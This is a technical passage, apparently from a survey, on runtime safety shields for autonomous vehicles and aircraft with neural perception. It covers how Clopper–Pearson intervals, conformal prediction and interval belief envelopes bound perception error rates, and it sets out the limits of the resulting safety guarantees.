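In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) therefore divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones and made a separate table for each. They then analysed 20-step runs that were entirely bright or entirely dark, and compared them with a pooled version in which the light at each step was a new random draw.

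Suppose, using invented rates, that the network misreads 1 per cent of bright images and 30 per cent of dark ones, and that a fifth of all runs are dark. The pooled error rate is 6.8 per cent, so if errors were independent, three misreadings in a row would happen about 3 times in 10,000. If the light stays the same throughout a run, they happen about 54 times in 10,000, nearly all of them in the dark. A belief filter that uses the pooled table also treats the three wrong readings as independent evidence, although they have a common cause.

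Errors can also occur together within a single image. To keep their model simple, Păsăreanu and colleagues treated errors in distance and heading as independent. If each output were wrong in 10 per cent of images, independent errors would make both wrong in 1 per cent, but if the same glare spoiled both outputs, both could be wrong in as many as 10 per cent. The researchers note that a table for pairs of distance and heading would be more precise. Such a table has 225 entries instead of 34, so each entry would be based on far fewer images.

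### An interval for each error rate

Even if all the images are independent, the counts give only an estimate of each rate. Scarbro and Mangal replace each estimate with a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion. Suppose there are n test images of state s, and the network gives output o for k of them. The designers choose a small probability α with which the interval may miss the true rate. The upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer such outputs would have a probability of only α/2. The lower limit is the rate at which k or more would have that probability. In symbols,

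Z⁻ = BetaInv(α/2; k, n − k + 1), Z⁺ = BetaInv(1 − α/2; k + 1, n − k)

BetaInv(q; a, b) is the point below which a beta distribution with parameters a and b has a fraction q of its probability. Any statistics program can compute it.

If the output never occurred in the test, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit needs no special function. At an error rate of p, the chance of no errors in n independent images is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to α/2 gives

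Z⁺ = 1 − (α/2)^(1/n)

With α = 0.05, this gives the limit of 0.168 mentioned earlier for 20 images without an error, and 0.012 for 300.

The 95 per cent means that if engineers repeated the whole test many times with new images, at least 95 per cent of the resulting intervals would contain the true rate. Scarbro and Mangal chose Clopper–Pearson because this guarantee holds for every sample size and every true rate. The Wilson interval, a common alternative, can miss the true rate more than 5 per cent of the time, especially when that rate is near 0 or 1. The rates of dangerous misreadings are usually near 0.

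For the TaxiNet images, the formula replaces each zero in the tables with a range. The network never gave heading output 2 for the 2,101 images in heading class 1, so the true rate may be as high as 0.18 per cent. It never mistook "far left" for "right" in 398 images, so that rate may be as high as 0.9 per cent. Păsăreanu and colleagues also computed confidence intervals for the probability that the whole system breaks a safety rule, but they left out every error that had not occurred in the data, so their intervals assume that the network cannot make these errors. The 398 images cannot establish this, but Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that formal proofs about the network could.

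### Covering the whole table

A monitor uses many error rates, and a single wrong one can make it allow an unsafe action. The 16-state version of TaxiNet has a table with 16 × 16 = 256 entries. If the interval for each entry missed the true rate 5 per cent of the time, about 13 intervals would be wrong on average.

Scarbro and Mangal solve this with the union bound: the probability that at least one interval misses is no greater than the sum of the individual probabilities. To keep the total at 5 per cent, the designers can allow each of the 256 intervals a probability of 0.05/256, or about 0.0002. The upper limits for an error that never occurred in the test then become:

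| Images of the state | One entry, 95% confidence | Whole table, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.168 | 0.37 |
| 300 | 0.012 | 0.030 |

The requirement on each interval is 256 times as strict, but the limits are at most about two and a half times as high, because they depend on the logarithm of α.

The union bound holds even when the misses depend on each other, as they do within a row, where an image that produces one output cannot also produce another. Scarbro and Mangal point out that designers can use narrower intervals if they can justify assuming independent misses. With 256 entries, however, this assumption would lower the first limit only from 0.370 to 0.369. A method that treats all the rates in a row together, using the fact that they add up to one, might narrow the intervals more.

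### Rare states need the most images

The width of an interval depends on the number of images of that state, not on the size of the whole test set. With 4,084 images from the centre line, the interval for the rate of correct readings there is 0.83 to 0.85 (at 95 per cent confidence for this one entry). With 398 images from the far left, the interval for the rate of misreading "far left" as "centre" is 0.33 to 0.43, more than four times as wide.

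Recording more ordinary operation narrows such a range slowly. Suppose a dangerous state appears in 0.2 per cent of recorded images and the network never misreads it in testing. A set of 10,000 images contains about 20 of that state, which gives a limit of 0.37 for the whole table. Another 10,000 ordinary images lower the limit to about 0.21. If the engineers instead stage the dangerous situation and take 280 more images of it, the limit falls to 0.030.

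This difference can decide whether a shield is usable. Suppose the prior probability of an obstacle is 0.3, as in the earlier example, and the network outputs "clear" 95 per cent of the time when the road is clear. After one "clear" reading, the probability of an obstacle is 14 per cent if the misreading rate is 0.37 and 1.3 per cent if it is 0.030. A shield that uses the worst rate in the interval and requires a 0.95 probability of safety blocks the car in the first case and lets it continue in the second.

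Demonstrating a very low error rate takes many test images. To show that a particular misreading of a state happens less than once in 1,000 images, at the confidence needed for the whole table, engineers need about 9,200 images of that state with no such error.

### Error rates that vary within a state

A state in these models usually covers a range of real situations, and the error rate can change within it. Suppose one state contains all distances to an obstacle between 20 and 40 metres, and the network misses the obstacle 2 per cent of the time at 20 metres and 30 per cent of the time at 40 metres. If most of the test images come from the near end, the overall rate may be 5 per cent. More images of the same kind narrow the interval around 5 per cent, but a car approaching the obstacle enters this state at 40 metres, where the rate is 30 per cent.

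Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, account for both limited data and variation within a state. They use confidence intervals for the limited data and logistic regression for the variation. The regression fits a smooth curve for the probability of detection as a quantity such as distance changes. The range for each state then has to allow for both the change across that state and the limited number of images. Their method covers perception with a yes-or-no output, such as whether a detector finds an obstacle.

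They prove that the resulting model is conservative with high probability, meaning that the lowest safety probability it gives is no higher than the real system's. They tested it on automatic emergency braking, first with an artificial perception component and then with the object detector YOLO11 in the driving simulator CARLA. Their models were conservative in these tests, while simpler ones were not. The curve could still fit poorly where detection changes abruptly, for example at the edge of a headlight beam.

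Cleaveland and Lu's group use the model to verify a system before deployment, so they calculate a safety probability for the whole system rather than a verdict on one action. Scarbro and Mangal write that Peper and colleagues, in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025), also seek guarantees from a finite number of samples. Peper's group combines verification, which calculates how safe a system is according to a model, with validation, which checks whether the model fits the real perception component. A confidence interval cannot replace validation, because the interval applies only to the conditions in which the engineers took their images.

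### Conformal prediction

A shield can also do without a table of error rates. Scarbro and colleagues use conformal prediction, a method that makes the perception component return a set of states instead of one. The designers choose how often the set must contain the true state, for example 95 per cent of the time, and this frequency is the coverage. The standard version for a network that gives each state a probability works as follows:

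1. Set aside n labelled images that played no part in training. These are the calibration images.
2. Give each one a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the network assigns to the true state. A high score means that the network almost ruled out the truth.
3. Sort the scores and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cut-off q.
4. In operation, return every state to which the network assigns a probability of at least 1 − q.

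With 99 calibration images and α = 0.05, the cut-off is the 95th smallest score. Suppose this score is 0.92. The set then contains every state to which the network gives a probability of at least 0.08. If the network gives a new image probabilities of 0.70 for "centre", 0.20 for "left", 0.07 for "far left" and 0.03 for "right", the set is {centre, left}.

The method assumes that the calibration images and the new image are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new image's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking (ignoring ties), so it is at or below the cut-off at least 95 per cent of the time. Whenever it is, the set contains the true state. This result holds even if the network's own probabilities are badly wrong, though a poor network produces larger sets.

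The shield admits only the actions that the state-based shield Ω allows in every state of the set:

Allowed(C) = all actions a that belong to Ω(s) for every s in C

Sometimes no action is safe in every situation in the set. In the taxiing model of Scarbro and colleagues, an aircraft at the far left that is heading left can stay on the taxiway only by turning right, but an aircraft already heading right exceeds the angle limit if it turns right again. If the set contains both situations, the shield has no action it can allow.

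With 15 possible states there are 32,767 such sets, and the number doubles with each additional state. Scarbro and colleagues therefore suggest computing the allowed actions only for the sets that occur during operation. Each set depends only on the current image, so the shield cannot use earlier readings to rule out states.

### What Scarbro and colleagues prove

Their theorem concerns a shield with perfect perception. As described earlier, their state-based shield excludes an action if the risk of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed look-ahead exceeds a limit, written λ. If the system then takes only allowed actions for n′ steps, the probability of reaching an unsafe state is at most

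1 − (1 − λ)^n′

This bound does not depend on the look-ahead. Over 30 steps, it is 96 per cent for λ = 0.1, which guarantees very little, and 26 per cent for λ = 0.01. The bound cannot be tightened in general, because Scarbro and colleagues give an example in which the probability of failure equals it.

The proof needs two further assumptions. The system must start in a state where the shield allows at least one action, and it must never be able to reach a stuck state. The second assumption is hard to satisfy because the shield's look-ahead is limited. For example, a shield that looks five steps ahead will let the system enter a one-way path that leads to certain failure in ten steps, and will block every action once the failure is five steps away. Scarbro and colleagues show that in some systems, actions that the shield allows are almost certain to lead to a stuck state, so there is no general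 limit on the probability of getting stuck. Designers can compute this probability for their own system, and change λ or the look-ahead if it is too high.

No such proof exists yet for the conformal shield itself. Scarbro and colleagues want to show that, with probability 1 − α, each allowed action carries a risk of at most λ. Even this guarantee would assume perfect perception and the safest possible actions from the next step on. The guarantee would follow directly if the calibration images came from the same distribution as the images the shielded system receives, but they do not. Scarbro and colleagues leave this guarantee, and one for whole runs, to future work.

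### How the conformal shield performed

For their test, they simulated a small wheeled robot on a taxiway in place of an aircraft. They collected 5,500 images from random positions and used 825 for calibration and another 825 for testing. They counted how often each set of states occurred for each true state in the test images. A model checker then computed the probabilities of failing, getting stuck and completing runs of up to 30 steps. They repeated this for coverage levels of 95, 99 and 99.5 per cent and for λ = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. In each setting, the controller chose the worst allowed action, a random one or the safest one. The baseline was a shield that used only the network's most likely state.

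The conformal shield generally failed less often than the baseline. At 95 per cent coverage it also completed more runs, because it rarely got stuck. At the higher coverage levels the sets became larger, the robot was very likely to get stuck, and it completed fewer runs than with the baseline. The baseline never got stuck, since each individual state had at least one allowed action. Much of the reduction in failures at high coverage therefore came from runs that ended early.

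The highest coverage level also depends on very few images. With 825 calibration images, the cut-off for 99.5 per cent is the 822nd smallest score, so only three images score higher. The evaluation uses raw counts from 825 test images, an average of 55 per state, so any error that none of them showed has probability zero in the model checker's results.

### Average coverage and coverage in each state

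The coverage guarantee is an average over all images, so it can hold even if the prediction sets usually miss one dangerous state when it is the true one. Far-left positions make up only 3.6 per cent of the TaxiNet test images, so a conformal method could miss the true position in every one of them and still reach average coverage of 96.4 per cent.

Suppose a car's perception component is tested on 1,000 images, 960 of a clear road and 40 with a pedestrian on it:

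| True state | Images | Sets that contain the truth | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 960 | 940 | 98% |
| Pedestrian | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

In the other 30 images with a pedestrian, the set contains only "clear", and the shield lets the car continue. The component meets its 95 per cent target, but the shield fails to protect three quarters of the pedestrians. This can happen because all states share one cut-off, and the common states largely determine it because they supply most of the scores.

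Designers can avoid this by calibrating a separate cut-off for each state, but this again requires enough images of every state. A cut-off for 95 per cent coverage needs at least 19 calibration images of the state, 99 per cent needs at least 99, and 99.5 per cent needs at least 199. With fewer, the position in step 3 is beyond the end of the list, and the method has to include that state in every set. An average of 55 images per state, as in the robot experiment, would be enough for 95 per cent but not for 99.

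### When the control policy changes

Average coverage also depends on how often the system visits each state, which depends on the controller. Suppose a new route planner sends the car through busier streets, and the share of images with a pedestrian on the road rises from 4 to 20 per cent. The network performs as before in each state, but coverage falls to 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.25, or about 83 per cent, because the new images are not exchangeable with the calibration images.

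Adding a shield has a similar effect, because it changes which actions the system takes and therefore which states it visits. The robot's calibration images, for example, came from random positions, but a robot that follows the centre line spends most of its time near the middle. Scarbro and colleagues suggest repeating a cycle of building the shield, collecting new images while it runs, and recalibrating. They have not yet investigated whether this leads to the guarantee they want.

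Scarbro and Mangal mention extensions of conformal prediction that correct for such changes. One approach gives the calibration images different weights. In the example, each image with a pedestrian would count five times as much as before, and each image of a clear road about 0.83 times as much. The designers would need to know the new frequencies to calculate these weights.

A table of emission probabilities needs no such correction. The rate at which the network reads "pedestrian" as "clear" comes only from images with a pedestrian, so it stays the same whether pedestrians appear in 4 or 20 per cent of all images. This is why Scarbro and Mangal describe perception by its rates in each state. The intervals around those rates serve another purpose, which is to allow for the difference between the rates counted in a finite test and the true rates in operation. (Fog or a dirty lens can change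 the rates themselves, which is a separate problem.)

However, the rates are independent of the controller only if the states are detailed enough. In the example with distances between 20 and 40 metres, a cautious controller might stop the car at 38 metres. The car then spends most of its time at a distance where the network misses the obstacle nearly 30 per cent of the time, and the error rate for the state rises far above the 5 per cent measured in the test. To prevent this, designers can divide the state into shorter ranges of distance or use an interval that covers the error rates across the whole state, as Cleaveland and Lu's group do.

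## Keeping an envelope of beliefs when perception error rates are uncertain

Test images give a range for each emission probability, and a shield must use these ranges to decide whether to allow a proposed action. Scarbro and Mangal built such a shield for systems with exactly known dynamics. It keeps a set that contains every belief the ranges allow, and evaluates each action under the least favourable belief in the set.

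### One belief or the least favourable one

Each entry Z(o|s) of the perception model has a lower limit Z⁻(o|s) and an upper limit Z⁺(o|s). A table of error rates is admissible if every entry lies within its limits and every row sums to one. Each admissible table produces its own belief from the same history of actions and outputs, so one history produces a set of beliefs.

A single-belief shield admits an action a if the action's safety score φ_a(b) reaches the threshold β for the single belief b it tracks. The interval shield admits a only if φ_a(b) ≥ β for every belief b in its set.

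If every range is a single value, the two rules are the same. If every range runs from 0 to 1, the outputs carry no information, and the least favourable belief puts all its probability on an unsafe state whenever one is possible. The interval shield then allows only actions that are safe in every possible state, like a shield that tracks the support. Test data narrow the ranges and so move the interval shield towards the case where the two rules are the same.

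Scarbro and Mangal reuse the state-based shield Ω unchanged because computing a shield directly for sets of beliefs scales poorly. The resulting interval shield checks only whether an action is acceptable now, so it can reach a situation where it has to block every action. The support-based shield of Carr and colleagues also looks ahead to avoid such situations.

### The two-state example with ranges

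In the earlier two-state example, the emission probabilities were 0.8 and 0.3. Scarbro and Mangal's full version gives a range for each entry:

| True state | Output o | Other output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 to 0.95 | 0.10 to 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.60 to 0.80 |

The probabilities in each row must add up to one, which narrows some of the ranges. In state 1, the other output has a probability of at most 0.3, so o has a probability of at least 0.7. Applying this constraint to both states gives o a range of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2.

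The system stays in its state whatever it does, and the belief in state 1 starts between 0.4 and 0.6. After output o, the new belief in state 1 is

b₁′ = b₁w₁ / (b₁w₁ + (1 − b₁)w₂)

where w₁ and w₂ are the emission probabilities of o in the two states. This value rises with b₁ and w₁ and falls with w₂. Its lowest value is therefore 0.4 · 0.7 / (0.4 · 0.7 + 0.6 · 0.4) = 7/13, and its highest is 0.6 · 0.9 / (0.6 · 0.9 + 0.4 · 0.2) = 27/31. A second output o repeats the calculation from these new limits:

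| | Single belief in state 1 | Range of beliefs in state 1 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| After one output o | 0.727 | 0.538 to 0.871 |
| After two outputs o | 0.877 | 0.671 to 0.968 |

If action a is safe only in state 1, these beliefs are also its scores. With a threshold of 0.6, the single-belief shield admits action a after the first output. The interval shield blocks it at that point because the score may be as low as 0.538, and admits it only after the second output.

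Ranges also prevent the permanent mistake that a single-belief filter makes when a particular misreading never occurred in testing. In the earlier example of 20 error-free test images, the misreading rate lies between 0 and 0.168, so one "clear" reading leaves the probability of an obstacle between 0 and 0.07. If the network then outputs "obstacle" twice, the upper limit rises to about 0.60 and then 0.97, so the shield blocks the car. The lower limit stays at zero because the first reading would have ruled out the obstacle if the misreading rate were zero. An action that is safe only if the object is there, such as setting a box down on a shelf, would therefore keep a score of zero until the dynamics allow the object to appear.

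### One update of the envelope

With two states, the belief set is an interval. With more states, it can have many corners. Each output can replace each corner with several new ones, because either end of each emission range may lead to an extreme belief. The number of corners can therefore grow exponentially with the number of steps.

Scarbro and Mangal therefore keep a belief envelope, a simpler set that contains the whole belief set. Their version stores the lowest and highest probability of each state, or 32 numbers for TaxiNet's 16 states. The shield updates these numbers by solving linear programs. A linear program maximizes or minimizes a linear expression under linear constraints, and standard software solves it reliably. The belief update contains a multiplication and a division that do not fit this form, so the method has to rewrite both.

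**Prediction.** The shield first applies the known dynamics to an unknown belief b from the current envelope:

y_s′ = Σ_s T(s, a, s′) b(s)

The transition probabilities are fixed numbers, so this step is already linear. The shield also computes the lowest and highest values each y_s can take, L_s and U_s.

**Weighting.** The output o then arrives, and the weight of state s becomes

u_s = y_s · w_s

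where w_s is the emission probability of o in state s. Both factors are unknown, and a linear program cannot contain the product of two unknowns. The McCormick relaxation replaces the product with four linear inequalities. Since y_s is at least L_s and w_s is at least its lower limit w⁻_s, the product (y_s − L_s)(w_s − w⁻_s) cannot be negative. Multiplying it out and writing u_s for y_s · w_s gives

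u_s ≥ L_s w_s + w⁻_s y_s − L_s w⁻_s

The other combinations of lower and upper limits give three more inequalities of the same kind. Every true product satisfies all four, but so do some other values. In the two-state example, y₁ = 0.5 and w₁ = 0.8 have the product 0.40, while the inequalities allow any u₁ from 0.39 to 0.41.

**Normalising.** The new belief in state s is its weight divided by the total weight, which Scarbro and Mangal call the total evidence:

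b′(s) = u_s / Σ_j u_j

The Charnes–Cooper transformation removes this division. It multiplies every variable by one unknown factor t and adds the constraint that the scaled weights sum to one. This forces t to equal 1 / Σ_j u_j, so the scaled weights are the new belief. A constraint such as y₁ ≤ 0.6 becomes t · y₁ ≤ 0.6 · t, which is linear because t · y₁ is a single variable in the new program. At the lower end of the two-state example, the weights are 0.28 and 0.24, the total evidence is 0.52 and t is 25/13. Scaling the weights gives the belief (7/13, 6/13). The transformation is exact, so it does not enlarge the envelope.

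To update the envelope, the shield solves two linear programs for each state, one to find its lowest probability and one to find its highest. Each program searches over all beliefs in the old envelope and all allowed emission probabilities at once. TaxiNet has 16 states, so the shield solves 32 of these programs after every output, each with about 65 variables. Finding the limits L_s and U_s takes another 32 smaller programs.

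**Admission.** One last program per action finds the lowest score in the new envelope:

minimise Σ_s b(s) · χ(s, a)

As before, χ(s, a) marks the states in which Ω allows a. This program has no division or products of unknowns, so it needs neither of the two tricks. The shield admits a if the result is at least β.

Designers can also account for uncertain error rates before deployment. *Verification of Uncertain POMDPs Using Barrier Certificates* (2018) presents a method that searches for a function of the belief that is negative for every starting belief, positive for every unsafe one, and never increases in an update, whichever probabilities within the intervals apply. If such a function exists, the belief can never become unsafe. In one test, a simulated Mars rover identified rocks with a sensor of uncertain accuracy. The guaranteed belief in the correct rock types rose from 0.12 to 0.57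 as more complex functions were allowed. This approach needs no linear programs during operation, but it has to cover every reading that might occur, while a runtime shield only has to handle the readings it receives.

### Why the envelope can only block more

If the old envelope contains every belief consistent with the history, the new one contains every belief consistent with the longer history, because the linear programs optimize over every combination of those beliefs and the admissible emission probabilities. By induction this holds at every step, so the correct belief is always in the envelope if the true error rates lie within their ranges. The lowest score over a larger set cannot be higher than the lowest over a smaller set it contains, so extra beliefs in the envelope can make the shield block a safe action but cannot make it admit one that the exact rule would block. Scarbro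 and Mangal base their guarantee for a whole run on this result.

One reason the envelope allows too many beliefs is that it stores a separate range for each state, which discards the relations between states. Suppose an aircraft is in one of two safe positions with a total probability of 0.95 and at one of two dangerous edges with a total probability of 0.05, and the readings don't determine how each total is divided. The envelope then stores a range of 0 to 0.05 for each edge and loses the fact that the two probabilities add up to 0.05. It allows a belief with 0.05 at both edges, so the lowest score of an action that is safe only away from the edges falls from 0.95 to 0.90. A shield with a threshold of 0.95 then blocks the action unnecessarily.

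Designers can prevent this by tracking more quantities, though each additional limit requires solving another linear program. An obvious choice is the total probability of the states in which a given action is safe. In the example, its lower limit would be 0.95, so the shield would allow the action.

Scarbro and Mangal also count the McCormick relaxation as a possible cause of needless blocking, but it causes none when each state has its own separate range, as in their method. For a fixed y_s, the smallest u_s that the four inequalities allow for any w_s is w⁻_s · y_s, and the largest is w⁺_s · y_s, where w⁺_s is the upper limit of w_s. The true product w_s · y_s can reach both values. The inequalities do allow false combinations, such as y_s = 0.5, w_s = 0.8 and u_s = 0.41, but a w_s of 0.82 would give the same u_s exactly, and the new belief depends only on the weights u_s. The relaxation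 could enlarge the envelope if the error rates of different states depended on each other, for example because the same fog affected them all.

### When a reading widens the range

The first output in the two-state example made state 1 more likely, but it also increased the width of its probability range from 0.20 to 0.33. The other output would have left a range from 1/13 to 3/7 (0.077 to 0.429), a width of 0.35. The range therefore grows whichever output the network produces.

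A stronger version of this effect is called dilation in the theory of imprecise probability, which represents uncertainty by sets of probability distributions. In *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities*, Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1993) investigated when it occurs. An observation dilates the probability of an event if, whatever its result, the new range of probabilities extends beyond the old one at both ends. In their example, a doctor tells a patient that the probability of a fatal disease is exactly one half. The patient then takes a blood test, and after either result the probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

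The two-state example is not a case of dilation, because the new range of 0.538 to 0.871 lies almost entirely above the old one. *Knowing Less After a Diagnostic Test* (Obradović and Ziegler, 2026) covers tests with two results and two possible states, where the starting probability is known exactly. It shows that dilation occurs exactly when some admissible pair of error rates makes the test uninformative and another does not. A test is uninformative if each result is equally likely in both states. In the example, the probability of o is at least 0.7 in state 1 and at most 0.4 in state 2, so o is evidence for state 1 under every admissible table.

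The example does show distention, a related concept that Stewart and Nielsen describe in *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*. The spread of a set is the largest difference between the probabilities that two of its members give to the same event, and distention occurs if this spread grows after every possible observation. Before the first output, the spread is 0.30, since one admissible model gives output o a probability of 0.70 and another gives it 0.40. After the output, the spread is 0.33 or 0.35, and the largest difference is in the probabilities given to the state. Stewart and Nielsen prove that dilation and distention can each occur without the other.

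True dilation needs a worse perception component. Suppose the belief that the road is clear is exactly 0.96 and the threshold for continuing is 0.95. The network outputs "clear" with a probability of 0.4 to 0.8 when the road is clear and 0.3 to 0.6 when it is blocked. These ranges overlap, so the network may be useless or even misleading. The belief in a clear road then changes as follows:

| | Lowest | Highest | Verdict |
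|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reading | 0.960 | 0.960 | Admit |
| After "clear" | 0.941 | 0.985 | Block |
| After "blocked" | 0.873 | 0.973 | Block |

The shield would allow the action without the reading but blocks it after either output. The two worst cases come from different tables. After "clear", the lowest belief comes from rates of 0.4 and 0.6, which would make "clear" evidence of a blocked road. After "blocked", it comes from rates of 0.8 and 0.3. No single table puts both beliefs below 0.96, because under any one table the average of the two beliefs, weighted by the probability of each output, equals the belief before the reading.

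*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2007) notes that in some decision problems with worst-case rules, the best plan is to ignore the observation. Obradović and Ziegler similarly conclude that a clinician who judges treatments by their worst-case expected result is better off not ordering a test if it causes dilation and costs anything.

A shield could also ignore an unreliable output, but its designers would have to decide this before the output arrives. In the road example, a shield that always ignores the network admits the action, which is safe 96 per cent of the time under every table. A shield that ignores only the output "blocked" admits the action only after that output, when the probability of a clear road may be as low as 0.873. Always ignoring the network still gives a weaker guarantee than Scarbro and Mangal's rule, because the 96 per cent is an average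 over both outputs, whereas their rule requires the threshold to hold after each history.

Dilation may also occur with real tests. Obradović and Ziegler re-examined an influential early study of chest scans for COVID-19 and found the data consistent with dilation. The study had judged the scans against a laboratory test that itself makes errors, so the scans' true error rates remained uncertain. The same problem would arise when testing a perception network if people had mislabelled some of the images.

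### One unknown table or a new one at every step

The belief set as first defined assumes one unknown table that stays fixed for the whole run. The envelope update is more conservative because it searches all admissible emission probabilities again after every output, so it also covers tables that change from step to step.

Two identical outputs hide the difference. In the two-state example, the lowest belief after each output o assumes the same rates, 0.7 and 0.4, so both assumptions give a lower limit of 0.671. Suppose instead that the network outputs o first and the other output second, from the same starting range of 0.4 to 0.6. The belief in state 1 then lies in these ranges:

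| Assumption about the table | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed but unknown | 0.200 | 0.663 |
| May change at every step | 0.127 | 0.771 |

To reach 0.127, the network would have to output o in state 1 with probability 0.7 at the first step and 0.9 at the second, which is impossible with a fixed table. The earlier obstacle example also let the error rate change between readings. Its upper limit of 0.60 assumes that the network misreads obstacles 16.8 per cent of the time at the first reading and never at the second. With one fixed rate, the limit would be 0.56.

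*Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the same distinction with a delivery drone. A dented blade makes the drone drift with an unknown but constant probability, while changing wind alters the probabilities during the flight. Earlier work had shown that assuming constant probabilities and assuming changing ones give the same worst-case performance if the controller can see the true state and the uncertainty about each state and action is separate from the rest. Bovy and colleagues prove that this does not always hold when the controller cannot see the state, so designers have to choose an assumption deliberately. They also define intermediate cases where some probabilities become fixed only during the run.

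A network may misread a state at a constant rate that the engineers had too few images to measure precisely. Scarbro and Mangal accept that a fixed table of error rates may suit this kind of sampling error better. They chose the more cautious assumption that the rates can vary between steps, partly because they want the guarantee to hold for any admissible errors at each step. This assumption also keeps the computation manageable, since the shield can discard the history after each update. With a fixed table, the shield would have to record which tables could have produced which beliefs, or recompute everything from the full history.

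The more cautious assumption can also cover conditions that change during a run, such as the light, but only if the error rates in each condition lie within the ranges. In the earlier example with bright and dark images, the error rate in a dark run is 30 per cent, so a narrow range around the pooled rate of 6.8 per cent would not cover it, even if the table may change.

### Sampling beliefs instead of bounding them

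Solving dozens of linear programs after every output can take too long for a large model, so Scarbro and Mangal also built a faster variant that keeps up to 500 individual beliefs. After each output, it draws 100 random sets of emission probabilities from the ranges and applies the ordinary belief update with them. It then computes the proposed action's score under each kept belief and compares the lowest score with the threshold.

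Each sampled belief comes from an admissible choice of error rates, so this variant keeps the relations between states that the envelope loses. But the samples cover only part of the belief set, so their lowest score may be higher than the true minimum. Suppose the lowest sampled belief in the two-state example comes from a starting value of 0.42 and emission probabilities of 0.72 and 0.38. Its score is about 0.578, so a shield with a threshold of 0.55 allows the action. The true minimum is 7/13, or about 0.538, so the exact rule would block it.

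The lowest score usually occurs when many emission probabilities are at their least favourable limits at once, and random draws rarely come close to that. If the draws are independent and uniform, the chance that every state's value falls within the worst tenth of its range is one in 100 with two states and one in 10¹⁶ with 16 states that all matter. Later steps can make the error worse, because they start from the beliefs that the sampler kept.

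The exact lowest score lies between the results of the two methods, since the envelope can only underestimate it and the sampler can only overestimate it. Scarbro and Mangal used this to measure how loose the envelope is on 200 simulated TaxiNet runs. When the sampler drew new error rates at every step, as the envelope allows, the two methods' lowest scores for an action differed by 0.048 on average. When it drew one table of error rates and kept it for the whole run, the average difference was 0.063. The increase of 0.015 is a rough estimate of how much looser the envelope is because it allows the table to change when the true table is fixed.

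Part of the 0.048 reflects low beliefs that the sampler missed, so the envelope may be tighter than this figure suggests. However, 0.048 is an average, and some gaps are much larger. When Scarbro and Mangal calculated the gap for each run instead of each action, the median was 0.36 with the sampler that drew new rates at every step. Even a gap of 0.048 can make a shield block an action it would otherwise allow. If an action's exact lowest score were 0.98, the envelope would give it only about 0.93, and a shield with a threshold of 0.95 would block it.

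## What the guarantee promises, and which errors void it

Scarbro and Mangal prove two theorems about their interval shield, one for a single admitted action and one for a whole run. Both hold only if the true error rates lie within the intervals, and each also depends on assumptions about the system that test images cannot confirm.

### One admitted action

Let h_t be the history of actions and outputs up to step t, and s_t the true state at that step. If the true perception model is among the admissible ones, then every action a that the shield admits satisfies

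Pr_Z[a ∈ Ω(s_t) | h_t] ≥ β for every admissible table Z

Given everything the system has observed, the probability that the state-based shield would allow the action is at least β, because the envelope contains the correct belief and the shield has checked that every belief in the envelope gives the action a score of at least β.

"Safe" here means that Ω allows the action, and Ω tolerates some risk of its own. In Scarbro and Mangal's version, Ω allows an action if it keeps the system in a set C of safe states with probability at least γ:

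Σ_{s′ in C} T(s, a, s′) ≥ γ

β limits the risk from not knowing the state, and γ limits the risk from the randomness of the motion. With β = 0.95 and γ = 0.99, an admitted action keeps the system in C with probability at least 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.94.

### A whole run

The second theorem extends this to H steps:

Pr_data( Pr[s_0, …, s_H all in C] ≥ (βγ)^H ) ≥ λ

The proof multiplies the risks of the individual steps:

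1. The system starts in C.
2. Suppose it is still in C at step t. By the first theorem, Ω allows the admitted action with probability at least β.
3. If Ω allows it, the next state is in C with probability at least γ. The system therefore survives the step with probability at least βγ.
4. Over H steps, the probability of surviving all of them is at least (βγ)^H.
5. All of this requires intervals that contain the true error rates, which happens with probability at least λ.

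The second step of the proof has a small gap. The first theorem gives the probability β conditional on the history alone, but the proof requires it conditional on both the history and the system having stayed in C so far. The gap is harmless if a system that leaves C never returns and Ω allows nothing outside C. States outside C then add nothing to an action's score, so ruling them out cannot lower the score.

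The inner probability in the theorem is over runs, each of which is a new draw. The outer probability, λ, is over the set of test images, which the engineers collect only once. If λ is 0.95, up to 5 per cent of such sets yield at least one interval that misses a true rate. When that happens, the engineers have no guarantee for any run of any aircraft, and they cannot tell from their own data that it has happened.

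The guarantee for a run shrinks quickly with its length. The table assumes γ = 1, which is the most favourable case:

| Steps | Guaranteed safety with β = 0.95 | Threshold needed for a 99% guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.358 | 0.9995 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.9999 |
| 36,000 | practically 0 | 0.9999997 |

The last row covers one hour of driving at ten decisions per second. If γ is below 1, the product βγ must reach the value in the last column, so the dynamics must be as reliable as the perception.

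A threshold of 0.9995 also requires far more test images. In the earlier obstacle example, the prior probability of an obstacle is 0.3 and the network outputs "clear" for 95 per cent of clear roads. The car can continue after one "clear" reading only if the network misreads fewer than about 1.1 in 1,000 obstacles as clear. To show this at the confidence needed for the whole table, engineers need about 8,300 obstacle images with no misreadings.

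The bound can be very pessimistic, because the proof assumes that every action outside Ω takes the system out of C. Suppose β = 0.95, γ = 0.99, and an action outside Ω still leaves the system in C 80 per cent of the time. Each step is then safe with probability at least 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.80, or about 0.98. The probability of staying safe for 20 steps is therefore at least about 67 per cent, but the theorem guarantees only 29 per cent.

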